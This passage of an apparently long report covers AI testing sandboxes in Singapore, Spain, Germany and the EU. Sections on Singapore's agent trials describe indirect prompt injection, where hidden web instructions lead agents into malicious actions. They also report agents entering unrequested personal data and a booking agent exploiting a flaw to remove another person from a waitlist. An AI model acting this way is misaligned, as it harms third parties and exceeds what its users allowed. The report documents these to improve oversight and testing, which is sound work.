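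An uncalibrated judge can make the same errors consistently. It may favour the application's answers if both use models from the same family, although PwC wrote that it had not seen this in its own assessments. A judge may also score longer answers higher or give different verdicts from one run to the next, as NHS England's did in the AI Airlock. The main report describes the pilot's calibration only in broad terms, so it is hard to know how closely the judges matched the experts.

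### Colonoscopy reports at Changi General Hospital

The pilot's medical case did not use an LLM judge. Changi General Hospital's application read the free-text reports from a patient's colonoscopy and from the laboratory that examined the tissue. A version of Anthropic's Claude extracted the main facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommended when the patient should return for another check. The recommendation was supposed to follow American clinical guidelines.

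The hospital hoped eventually to use the application at scale without a person verifying each summary. It already scored the quality of summaries automatically with a popular open-source tool, but wasn't sure the scores matched a doctor's judgment. Such scores may weight every statement equally, even though a wrong polyp count can make an otherwise excellent summary useless.

SoftServe, the testing firm, split the task into parts. As the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes, the hospital changed its instructions so that the application listed eight key facts in a fixed format. Medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into ordinary code that produced a recommendation from any set of facts. Its scripts could then check whether:

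- the application extracted the right facts
- it gave the right recommendation
- the facts were consistent with one another (a patient with no adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, can't have a largest adenoma)
- the recommendation followed from the facts the application itself had extracted

These checks distinguish reading mistakes from reasoning mistakes, which need different fixes. They also showed that the application sometimes made the right recommendation from wrong facts, which a test of the final answer would have missed. SoftServe suggested that this could happen because several criteria can lead to the same advice. For example, if one large polyp already calls for an early return visit, miscounting the small ones may make no difference, but the same mistake might change the advice for another patient.

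The test itself had gaps. SoftServe's code did not cover some unusual cases, and the application's reasons for a recommendation were sometimes unclear. The case study also suggests that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight at once, but the comparison is weak evidence because the case study describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference answers.

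The work took about 30 hours, which is not much time for a medical product. The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential. Even a perfect score on 100 reports would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, and the testers thought 100 documents too few to capture how much such reports vary. Their advice was much more cautious than the hospital's original plan. They concluded that an expert had to stay involved both while the system was being built and afterwards, and suggested that the application quote the passage behind each fact and send low-confidence cases to a person.

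### An assistant for money-laundering investigators

Banks use software that raises an alert when a customer or payment looks suspicious, and an investigator then decides what to do. Tookitaki's FinMate summarizes each alert and has a chatbot that answers the investigator's questions. A wrong name or amount could lead the investigator to clear a criminal or pursue an innocent customer.

The testing firm Resaro measured precision, as TORTUS AI had for its notes. It also measured recall, the share of the necessary facts that a summary includes. A summary that contains one correct fact and omits nine has perfect precision and very poor recall, so neither figure is enough alone. A language model extracted the facts from each summary, and fixed rules then compared them with the correct values, so the model did not have to judge whether the summary was good.

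Resaro had no real customer data, so it had to create its own. The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) reports that half of the 400 test summaries were in English, spread across alerts involving few, several or many people, and 100 were in Mandarin. For the remaining 100, Resaro deliberately damaged the input with missing values, typing errors, negative ages or contradictory details. It also put 300 queries to the chatbot, some of which broke the rules, such as requests for another customer's personal data or for ways to close alerts automatically.

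The project took about 150 hours of staff time, including 120 from Resaro's staff. Computing cost roughly 290 Singapore dollars. Other companies provided free access to language models, which would have cost about $6 at market prices, according to the case study's estimate. For a small firm that wants to test its product, the main expense is skilled staff.

Better design would have saved much of that time. FinMate's answers had no consistent structure, so Resaro had to write custom programs to find the facts in them. Resaro and Tookitaki recommended that developers plan for testing from the start by keeping detailed logs and documentation. As with the hospital, the public can read how the test worked but not how well FinMate performed. Invented data also limits what the scores could have shown, because it contains only the kinds of mess the testers thought of.

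### What went into the Starter Kit

A model that does well on a public benchmark can still fail inside a product, for example because the product retrieves the wrong document or a filter blocks a harmless question. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, makes this point about standard leaderboards. The pilot's organisers similarly argued that a product's reliability depends on its setting and on everything connected to the model. A hospital, for example, can tolerate far fewer made-up answers than a staff helpdesk.

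They also found that subject experts were needed throughout, to narrow down the risks, define good answers, annotate data, check automatic judges and interpret results. Deployers tended to accept this in principle but underestimate how much of the experts' time it would take.

IMDA turned these lessons into a voluntary guide. It published a draft for consultation in May 2025, alongside the pilot's findings, and more than 60 companies commented. In January 2026, IMDA published version 1.0 as the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The final version added bias in decision making.

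IMDA credits the pilot as a rich source of insights, and its influence on the kit is clear. The kit recommends that companies identify relevant risks, test for them, and then assess the results. It advises testing the whole product first and then its components, because a correct answer can hide a fault in a component, as it did at Changi General Hospital. It also advises having experts test a smaller sample to check that an automatic judge works, which repeats PwC's essay in the pilot report almost word for word.

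The pilot report also contains at least one mistake, which the Starter Kit repeats, citing the report. In another of the report's essays, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent prompts is 0.9999 to the power *n*, which for 10,000 prompts is about 37%. A tester would need around 92,000 prompts to reach 99.99% confidence. The correct number strengthens the essay's case against brute-force testing. It also means that a pilot test with 300 prompts would have only about a 3% chance of catching such a failure even once.

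The kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for ordinary tests on a narrow topic and 100 to 200 on a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases where the risk is higher. Each organisation sets its own pass mark, because no single standard would suit both a diagnostic tool and a shop's chatbot. That is reasonable, but a customer can learn little from a pass unless the company also publishes the threshold and the test.

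### What participants publish

Sandbox participants must produce a case study on the application, its risks, the test methods and the practical difficulties, but the deployer and tester don't have to share the results with anyone else. In the pilot, IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, and some deployers, including a European insurer, stayed anonymous.

Confidentiality probably made recruitment easier, since few banks would want a public record of their chatbot's errors. But it also means outsiders can't tell how often the 17 applications failed, whether the deployers fixed what the testers found, or whether any of them withdrew a product. TORTUS AI's case study for the AI Airlock gave readers more information about the product, because it included drift rates that were not especially flattering.

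Participants also volunteer, and companies that invite an outside tester are probably more careful than average. They choose which risks to examine, so a deployer worried about accuracy could leave out security. The pilot's low count for security may reflect such choices as much as the actual danger. The testing firms hope to win customers through the sandbox, which gives them a reason to be thorough but also a reason not to embarrass a client.

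The pilot is therefore good evidence about how to test generative AI applications, but weak evidence about how well they work. It also did not test the underlying models themselves, so it could detect frontier-model risks only where they appeared in a particular product.

### AI agents on government websites

Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps and can take actions as well as answer questions. In August 2025, Google and three Singaporean agencies, IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) and the Government Technology Agency, began a separate sandbox to test computer-use agents for about four months. These agents take screenshots of a web page, work out what is on it, and click and type as a person would. The technology minister, Josephine Teo, said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at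 Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* that agencies would get early access to Google's version, Project Mariner.

The partners published their findings in May 2026. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) summarises the three public-sector uses they picked, which had different levels of risk.

The first was checking government websites for faults. The partners planted inactive pages, filler text and links to unfinished versions of a site, and the agent correctly identified them. It also tested search functions and measured response times. Because the partners had planted the faults, they could tell whether the agent's answers were right, though real faults may be less obvious. Mistakes in this task do little harm, since an engineer can check the agent's findings by looking at the page.

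In the second use, agents tested the safety of other AI products by typing large numbers of prompts into chatbots. This saved much of the manual work, although CSA acknowledges that the agents made some errors. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* adds that agents entered prompts with close to full accuracy, even across languages and formats. Entering prompts is easier than judging the answers, however. Early on, the model's own content filters blocked test prompts that looked harmful. Safety testers need to send such prompts, so the partners concluded that some controls should be adjustable in a testing environment, within limits.

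The third use carried the most risk for the public. The agent guided people through applications for social assistance and asked about missing or inconsistent details. CSA thinks this could reduce the need for helplines and in-person help. But when the partners gave the agent information that the application did not require, it entered some of it anyway in a significant number of cases, and only occasionally asked a person first. This might reveal a medical or family matter that the agency had no reason to know. Screenshots can also capture personal data that happens to be on the screen.

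### When a person should approve an action

The partners recommended matching human oversight to the risk. An agent may need approval before it takes a higher-risk action. Someone can review a lower-risk action afterwards, provided that it is reversible and anyone harmed has a way to get the harm put right. Checking a web page would be lower-risk, but submitting a benefits claim would probably be higher-risk, because a wrong figure could cost a family money before anybody noticed.

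Asking users to approve every action would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, and could make them less careful about what they approve, as the MHRA feared for clinicians. The hard part is deciding which actions are risky, which needs to be done before the agent starts work. The partners also wanted safeguards in the model and in the organisation's systems, so that protection would not depend only on the user's attention.

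Part of the reason is a threat called indirect prompt injection, which CSA names as the most prominent cybersecurity risk. An agent has to read web pages, emails or documents to do its job, and the language model inside it can't always distinguish content from instructions. If an attacker hides a command in something the agent reads, the agent may carry it out as though its user had asked, and the user may see nothing unusual.

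The partners tested this by exposing agents to pages where hostile instructions could plausibly appear, such as in advertisements. Fintech News Singapore reports that these instructions could lead an agent to treat the malicious action as a necessary step in its real task. In the social assistance trial, the agent also occasionally went to other, potentially malicious websites after treating ordinary text on a page as instructions. This is worrying for a public service because its users have little choice about which websites the process involves.

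The findings show which problems occur but not how often, since phrases such as "a significant number of cases" can't be compared with the next model's results. Google also supplied the technology and helped write the report, though the report describes several failures of Google's own product, which makes it more credible than a simple success story. The agents that companies can buy in late 2026 are more capable than the ones in this trial, so the findings about what the agents couldn't do are probably more outdated than the warnings about approval and hidden instructions.

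### Testing how an agent reached its result

In October 2026 the government was still running trials on how to use AI agents responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). On 14 October IMDA published a second starter kit, this one for testing agents. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the kit draws on the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the work of Singapore's AI safety institute and consultations with more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

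The new kit extends the pilot's advice to look inside the product. Testers examine the agent's logs to see which tools it used, what information it accessed, and whether it stayed within its permissions, as Chee (2026) explains in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia that a user had asked to book a gym class. The agent exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success.

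The same day, the foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Pilot participants had asked for an accreditation scheme, among other things, and all five firms, counting PwC as one network, are on the pilot's list of testers. Their experience with real products is a sensible qualification, but the firms that helped shape the guidance are also the first to benefit from official recognition. Ng encouraged other experienced testers to apply. Accreditation lasts one year and covers particular kinds of testing, but it doesn't certify the applications a firm has tested.

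## What did Spain's sandbox for high-risk AI systems produce?

Spain's sandbox started with the law, which Singapore's testers mostly left aside while measuring how products behaved. From April 2025, the organisations behind 12 high-risk AI systems studied what the AI Act would require of them, adapted their systems and assessed their own compliance. Eleven systems had completed the programme by its closing event on 12 June 2026. The main public result is a set of 16 guides to the Act's requirements.

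Spain created its sandbox before the AI Act was finished. The decree that established it, BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), used a November 2022 draft as its reference. The sandbox was therefore a pilot for the Act rather than a sandbox under Article 57, so a company's self-assessment under the decree has no effect outside the sandbox, unlike an Article 57 exit report.

### How the ministry chose 12 systems

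Spain's digital ministry (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital) received 44 applications by the end of January 2025. Its final decision, *Resolución de la Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), lists 12 admissions and 29 rejections but doesn't account for the other three applications.

Officials scored each application out of 100. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's slides for applicants, *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), allot up to 30 points for impact on society or business, up to 25 for the type of organisations involved, such as start-ups, and only 5 for how explainable and transparent the algorithm was.

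The ministry then took the two best applications in each sector, which gave it a wider range of products but not the 12 highest scores. Shakers, which matches freelancers with projects, got in with 54 points. Galicia's health service scored 67 and was turned away because two other medical products had scored slightly higher.

Nine applications failed because their documents didn't show that the product was high-risk. Some may have been badly written, but the failures could also mean that companies struggle to tell whether the Act's heaviest duties apply to them, which is the first thing they need to know about it.

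The ministry described the chosen systems in Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

| Sector | Participant | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Estimates from bank transactions whether people will repay loans |
| Essential services | A Galician technology research centre | Processes transcripts of emergency communications at the region's 112 centre |
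| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks customers' ages at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds on surveillance video |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs by how well they fit a vacancy |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with companies' projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Looks for incidents and anomalies in transport infrastructure |
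| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data flows in a system for managing electricity distribution remotely |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions about standard operating instructions |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps treat and prevent sleep problems, using data from wearable devices |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated phone calls |
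| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of metabolic diseases such as diabetes |

No system came from education, migration or justice. The few applicants in those fields scored too low or didn't show that their product was high-risk. The pilot therefore offers no direct experience with software that assesses asylum claims, for example.

Airbus built its assistant on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which was in the sandbox only as a component of Airbus's product. The decree allowed general-purpose systems and the large models behind them to take part in their own right, but the call for applications announced by the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2024) was open only to high-risk systems.

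### Training and adaptation

The ministry's department for digitalisation and AI ran the programme. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025) names four other authorities that took part: AESIA (Spain's AI supervision agency), the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency. In June 2025, two months after the programme started, the ministry also appointed 40 independent experts to advise participants.

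Taking part was free, but participants were not paid for their time. The programme cost about €4.3 million, funded by Spain's recovery plan, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). That is roughly €360,000 per admitted system, although the programme also produced guides for non-participants.

In the first phase, participants took classes on each of the Act's requirements. In the second, each participant compared its system with the requirements and wrote an adaptation plan, which set out the missing measures, the work they would take and a timetable. Participants then carried out their plans with help from officials and the experts.

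### Did anyone run the products?

The ministry calls the third phase "verification" of compliance with the AI Act. But in another version of the same announcement, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital calls it "support" for compliance. The procedure in the decree has elements of both:

1. The company checked its own work against its plan and submitted a declaration with supporting documents.
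2. Officials examined the documents, mainly those on quality management, the technical design and monitoring after sale.
3. If they were satisfied, the company presented its self-assessment and defended it.
4. If they were not, the company had three months to put things right, and officials could ask for specific tests.

A product could pass this procedure without an official running it. The ministry also planned a simulated conformity assessment to prepare for the real one.

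AESIA's descriptions of the testing are hard to reconcile. In *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), AESIA reports that the simulations covered robustness, demographic bias and error rates as well as documents, and defines a sandbox as a place to test a system in real conditions. But in its checklist manual (2025), the agency calls the Spanish sandbox a "theoretical" test environment focused on training and advice.

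Neither document gives any results or explains who ran the tests or on what data. The companies probably measured their own systems and officials read the figures, but the published sources don't confirm this. By comparison, the MHRA published the companies' methods and many of their results from the AI Airlock.

### One requirement worked through

Two of the 16 guides introduce the AI Act, 13 cover particular obligations, and the last is the manual for 12 checklists. AESIA (2025) explains in its second introductory guide that versions of the guides existed before the sandbox began. Participants used these and suggested improvements, so the guides are best understood as official drafts that companies tried out. AESIA doesn't show which passages changed as a result.

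Risk management is a good example of how they work. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to identify and reduce the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and keep reviewing the risks for as long as the system is in use. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't define "acceptable", so a small company could easily get stuck deciding what qualifies.

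In the guide to this article, AESIA (2025) uses an imaginary system that recommends employees for promotion. The company works through these steps:

1. It decides how much risk it will accept. It rates likelihood from 1 to 3 and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies them, so the worst possible score is 15. Because promotions affect people's rights, it sets a low limit of 4.
2. It lists the system's components and what could go wrong with each. Training data that under-represents a group could lead to discrimination, and the person responsible for the data could leak employees' details.
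3. It scores each risk. With nothing controlling access to the database, a leak gets 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The result, 12, is well over the limit.
4. It chooses a response. Here it restricts access according to each person's role, which AESIA assumes will cut the score to 4. The company can now accept the remaining risk or reduce it further.
5. It records the remaining risk and sets dates for reviewing it.

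The fourth step is the weak one. A leak would do as much harm as before, so a score of 4 means that its likelihood has fallen from 3 ("very likely") to 1 ("unlikely"). AESIA gives no evidence for so large a drop, and the person responsible for the data, who was the original threat, would probably keep their access under the new rules. A real company would need firmer evidence, such as access records or security test results.

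The company also chooses its own limit. If it had chosen 12, it could have accepted the leak without doing anything. AESIA describes a limit of about 12 as high and recommends a low one where a system could seriously affect people, but it acknowledges that the scoring is subjective. The method can't establish what is acceptable, but the company has to write down its judgement, so an inspector can challenge it.

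The matching checklist is a spreadsheet of recommended measures. For each measure, the company enters how difficult it expects the work to be and picks one of eight levels to describe its progress. The spreadsheet then fills in what remains to be done.

| The company's situation | What the spreadsheet tells it to do |
|---|---|
| It has neither written down nor introduced the measure | Document and implement |
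| It has a written policy but hasn't introduced the measure | Implement |
| It uses the measure but has nothing in writing | Document |
| It has done both | Nothing, adaptation complete |
| It considers the measure unnecessary for its system | Nothing |

This is a practical way to plan the work, especially for a company without a compliance department. But the levels only show whether a measure exists, so a company that ran and documented a bias test could mark that measure complete even if the test had found serious bias. In an annex to the risk guide, AESIA suggests separate indicators of how well measures work, and a careful company would use these alongside the levels.

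Companies in the sandbox could also add their own measures, which the ministry accepted or rejected. These additions might have been the clearest sign of what officials learned from industry, but the manual doesn't report how many there were.

### Guides in place of standards

Companies would normally use harmonised standards, the official European technical standards for the Act. The one for risk management, prEN 18228, was still in development when AESIA published the guides in December 2025. In June 2026, the ministry was still waiting for the standards for high-risk systems.

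The guides filled part of this gap. They are not binding and, unlike the standards, create no presumption of conformity. But they come from authorities that expect to enforce the Act, so they are a better clue than a consultant's opinion to what a Spanish inspector will look for. If the final standards take a different approach, early adopters may have to redo some of their work.

AESIA expects the standards to set out what companies must do, while the guides go into more detail on how to do it. If so, the guides could stay useful after the standards arrive. They may also have influence outside Spain. On its page *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, AESIA describes them as a basis for the European Commission's own guides.

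The December versions predate the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, and AESIA promised to update them once the amendments were approved. At least two parts need updating. The risk guide describes real-world testing outside a sandbox as an option for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but the amendments extended that option to additional regulated products, so a company relying on the old text might wrongly rule out such a test. The guidance on data also needs to reflect the wider permission to use sensitive data to counter bias.

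### Little evidence about the products

The pilot produced much more information about the law than about the 12 systems. The guides explain how Spanish officials interpret Article 9, but they don't report how often Herta's software mistakes one face for another or whether Adevinta's ranking treats men and women equally. Even their examples come from five invented products, including the promotion system and a smart insulin pump.

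Confidentiality is part of the reason, because the decree protects the information companies hand over and officials need a company's agreement before using its practices as an example. The ministry promised an evaluation report to each participant that finished, plus a public report on the sandbox's results. The ministry's closing announcement mentions diplomas and guides but neither kind of report. Norway's authority, by contrast, made publicity a condition of taking part.

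The announcement also doesn't name the system that dropped out or give a reason. The decree allowed companies to withdraw, let the ministry reconsider a company's place after a major change to its product or ownership, and required any company that still failed verification after the extra three months to leave early. A failed verification would be an important finding, but the system may have left for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a change of owner, so 11 out of 12 can't be read as a pass rate.

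AESIA reports that the guides helped participants prepare for the Act and improve their internal quality and security. This is plausible after a year of free advice, but AESIA gives no examples, and the closing announcement quotes the secretary of state but none of the companies. Whether the €4.3 million was well spent depends mostly on how many other companies use the guides, and the announcement has no figures on that.

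The sandbox has had only one cohort so far. AESIA plans further calls under an AI bill that the Spanish government approved on 26 May 2026. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) still listed it as a bill at the end of August. The bill would let sector supervisors set up their own sandboxes. Each sandbox would have to include the bodies responsible for policy in that sector and for the fundamental rights at stake.

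## What have other EU countries tried, and what must they now build?

Germany started a pilot with two AI systems in May 2025, a month after Spain's pilot began work with 12. Three authorities ran it: the Bundesnetzagentur (which regulates energy and telecoms networks), the federal data protection commissioner, and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. Over seven months they simulated an AI Act sandbox to learn how a real one should work. The pilot also let the Bundesnetzagentur practise for a role it expected to get, since a draft law of September 2025 would make it responsible for Germany's AI Act sandboxes.

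### Two medical products and three laws

Both participants came from the medical device sector, and the authorities have not named them. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, published in English in April 2026, each company agreed with the authorities on a schedule equivalent to a sandbox plan and worked with them for about five months. At the end, each received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

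The main legal issue was the overlap between the AI Act, the EU's Medical Device Regulation and the GDPR. For example, if a company is developing software that looks for tumours in scans, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that the software is safe and works. The AI Act adds requirements on the quality of the data used to develop it, and the GDPR restricts how the company can obtain patients' scans. If the company asked a different authority about each law, it could get three correct answers that are hard to follow together.

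Nobody tested either product. Both were at an early stage, and neither company had test data that it could lawfully use. The overlap between the laws may have partly caused this shortage of data, since two of them require evidence that the third makes difficult to collect.

The authorities describe the pilot as fruitful in every respect, but the public can check only part of that. The final report has plenty of advice on running a sandbox. It mentions the overlap between the three laws but doesn't explain how a company should deal with it, which is probably what other makers of medical AI would most like to know. By contrast, the MHRA published the reasoning on each product in the AI Airlock, even where the participants reached no agreement.

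The companies did get help finding out which authority was responsible for what, which the Bundesnetzagentur calls an important practical benefit. It also found that companies often expect more than a sandbox can give. Officials can explain what they expect a company to do under the law, but they don't act as its lawyers, and the authorities recommend making this clear at the start.

### Which projects are ready for a sandbox?

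The German authorities concluded that a sandbox should accept a company only if many others share its legal question, the uncertainty is a substantial obstacle to innovation, and consulting a lawyer wouldn't resolve it. They thought companies that just want general advice should go elsewhere. Norway's Datatilsynet applied much the same test, aiming to help many organisations by helping one.

They also want a product that is advanced enough to have detailed plans, technical documentation and testable software, but that the company can still change. Officials should check before admission that suitable test data exists.

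The pilot's participants would have failed that last check. But if a sandbox excluded early projects, companies would get advice only after making their most expensive design decisions. In Britain, for example, Good With dropped voice recordings from its app because the ICO raised the issue early. The German authorities therefore suggest that a sandbox could take products at different stages and offer different help at each. An early project might get a study of whether the idea is legally feasible, and a nearly finished one a final technical check.

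This seems the best approach, as long as the authority records which kind of project it ran. Otherwise, a company that only discussed its plans could show customers its exit report as if officials had tested the product.

Companies may also have to submit a business plan so that officials can judge the product's relevance to the market and to society. The Commission's draft rules included a similar criterion, economic viability, which the EDPS criticised. A business plan does have a clear legal use, because it should state who will use the software and for what, which can affect whether the software is high-risk.

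The authorities also want each company to provide contacts who understand the whole project and have enough time for it. Large organisations can do this more easily than start-ups, which is why Norway's sandbox ended up with so many public bodies. The AI Act gives small companies priority, but that won't help those that can't spare an employee.

### Trade secrets and competitors

Confidentiality was particularly important to both companies. The authorities advise agreeing before the work starts, in writing if necessary, exactly how officials will treat company secrets. They also recommend attaching a publishable summary to each exit report, so that other companies can use the conclusions without seeing the secrets.

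How to advise competing companies fairly remained a harder, unsolved problem. To get useful advice, a company may have to show officials a lot of technical detail. If a competitor with a similar product enters the sandbox a year later, the same officials will advise it and will remember what they learned. Using that knowledge could reveal the first company's work to the second, while ignoring it would mean giving the second company worse advice than they could. Publishing a summary of only the legal conclusions would reduce the problem, because both companies would start from the same text.

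The pilot also did not settle how lessons should reach lawmakers. In Germany, the authorities that supervise products are often at a lower level of government than the parliament or EU institution that wrote the law. In NAV's case in Norway, nobody had the job of taking the conclusion further.

### Privacy sandboxes in France, Sweden, Denmark and Luxembourg

Some EU countries had sandboxes like Norway's before they had to prepare for the AI Act. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, devoted one round of its sandbox to AI in public services. Participants included the employment agency France Travail and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris.

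Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, worked with two health care providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, on federated learning, in which each provider trains a model on its own patients' records and shares the model instead of the records. People can sometimes extract information about individuals from a trained model, so sharing it could still legally count as sharing personal data.

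Denmark's data protection authority and its digital agency opened a joint AI sandbox in 2024, and Luxembourg's data protection authority also has one. As a result, both countries have officials who know how to scope a project and work with a company. But these programmes have dealt mainly with privacy law, and an AI Act sandbox must also cover accuracy, human oversight and risk management.

Financial regulators also have useful experience with sandboxes. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Deirdre Ahern, a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin, lists 19 member states that had a working fintech sandbox in 2024. They include Denmark, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden, but not France or Germany.

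### A deadline that moved by a year

The AI Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox. The Commission was supposed to set common rules for them, but Marcelin noted that it had not adopted any by April 2026. Countries had to choose between building a sandbox that might not fit the rules and waiting until it was too late to build one by the deadline.

The EU then postponed the deadline less than a week before it fell. Parliament approved the amendments to the AI Act on 16 June and the member states did so on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

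| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | The Commission publishes draft rules for AI Act sandboxes |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments to the AI Act take effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Original deadline for national sandboxes |
| 9 September 2026 | The Commission proposes a recommendation on sandboxes of all kinds |
| 10 November 2026 | The Commission adopts the rules for AI Act sandboxes |
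| 4 December 2026 | Member states agree the recommendation |
| 2 August 2027 | New deadline for national sandboxes |

The new deadline is 2 August 2027, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* confirms. A member state can meet its obligation alone or through a joint sandbox with other countries, which would suit small states with few AI specialists.

The still often cited count of one running sandbox in the EU dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to how many were running at the end of 2026. Any count also depends on how a sandbox is defined. A strict count in 2025 would have excluded both Spain's pilot and Germany's simulation, because neither was a sandbox under Article 57.

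Countries that aren't ready can keep running pilots. The recitals of the November 2026 regulation, reproduced by Europalov, encourage pilots even before a country has designated its authorities. But only a designated authority can set up a sandbox under the Act. A company in such a pilot would get advice and practice, but probably not protection from fines or an exit report that inspectors must take into account.

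### Who gets in, and who pays?

The adopted regulation, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, applies to every AI Act sandbox, including regional and joint ones. Its recitals discuss the draft's criteria for choosing participants, except economic viability, and explain how authorities should apply them.

The Commission interprets innovation broadly. A company can qualify for a sandbox with a new use of existing technology, or with a new way of complying with the law or protecting people's rights. A hiring tool that works like its competitors might qualify if its maker has found a better way to detect bias.

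Authorities may add criteria they can justify, focus on particular sectors for a time, and take their own capacity into account. Rejected applicants may appeal under national law and have a right to see their file and learn the reasons. In Spain's pilot, Galicia's health service lost out to lower-scoring applicants from other sectors. An authority that did the same under the new rules might have trouble defending the decision unless it had announced its sector priorities beforehand.

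Public bodies get the same terms as small companies, which normally pay nothing. This could matter a great deal if other countries attract as many public bodies as Norway did. Larger companies may have to cover the authority's actual costs for their participation. Under the European Commission's December 2025 draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a company with no office or branch in the EU could also apply, but it would have to pay a fee and appoint a representative in the EU who could be held liable.

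The recitals only encourage authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer companies to it. Several EU programmes have such infrastructure, including the Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try AI products in sectors such as health care. A sandbox could therefore consist mostly of meetings and documents, as Germany's simulation did, and authorities could send companies elsewhere for tests.

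A sandbox can run real-world tests of cars, aircraft and other products with their own approval systems only to the extent that lawmakers have written the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the laws on those products. For medical devices, the authority responsible for devices should take part, so a test of one of the German products would involve at least an AI authority, a device authority and a data protection authority.

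### How long does it last, and how does it end?

The 2025 draft gives the most detailed guidance on how long a sandbox project should last and how it ends, though the final wording may differ. It sets no maximum length. The length should depend on the authority's resources, the project's complexity and how many of the Act's requirements the company and authority want to examine. They can agree on an extension up to 30 days before the project's planned end.

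The authority has up to three months to decide on an application and up to two months after the project ends to deliver the exit report. If the work took five months, as in Germany, a company could wait ten months from application to report, plus the time needed to agree the plan. In a sandbox that opened on the last permitted day, the first reports might not arrive until June 2028. The AI Act takes full effect that year, according to EPRS, so some companies would get their reports after, or shortly before, the duties they wanted help with began to apply.

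An authority may also suspend a project or end it early if the company breaks the sandbox plan, if testing reveals serious risks that nobody can reduce enough, or if the company asks to stop and gives its reasons. The authority must then tell the AI Office why. Publishing these reasons would be useful, as Spain's ministry has not explained why one of its 12 systems dropped out.

When a company finishes a sandbox, the written proof must list the legal requirements that the authority evaluated. The exit report must also explain how the parties resolved the main legal issues and record any serious incidents. Neither document counts as a declaration of conformity, in which a provider formally states that its system meets the Act's requirements.

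The draft also lets the authority publish key findings that contain no confidential information when a company wants its exit report kept private. The company should mark in the sandbox plan what it considers confidential, and the authority can presume that it may disclose anything else. A start-up should probably take legal advice on that part of the plan, since an oversight could make a trade secret public.

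If a market surveillance authority later investigates a product from the sandbox, the sandbox authority must give it further information on request. An inspector may therefore learn about a weakness that the company discussed openly in the sandbox. That is reasonable from the public's point of view, but it may discourage some companies from being frank, and a sandbox is not much use unless they are.

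### The Council's recommendation

The non-binding recommendation that member states agreed on 4 December 2026 covers sandboxes for all kinds of products. Divissenko argues that it still matters because it could simplify regulation from the bottom up and help build a shared culture of innovation in Europe.

Under the recommendation, member states should set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable, who owns the intellectual property, and how a product gets to market after the trial, The Brussels Times reports. They should also have a procedure for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. Countries that share a sandbox should agree in advance how to divide responsibility. The recommendation also encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes, which would make it easier to compare results between countries.

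Its most important difference from the AI Act's system is that it allows temporary exemptions. A national authority can't suspend the AI Act for a participant, but a member state can relax its own laws if its legislation permits that. Germany already has provisions that do, known as experimentation clauses. For an AI company held up by a national rule on, say, delivery robots, a sandbox with an exemption could be more useful than one under Article 57. A company with questions about both national rules and the AI Act might need two sandboxes, which the November regulation allows.

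### Can a company choose the mildest sandbox?

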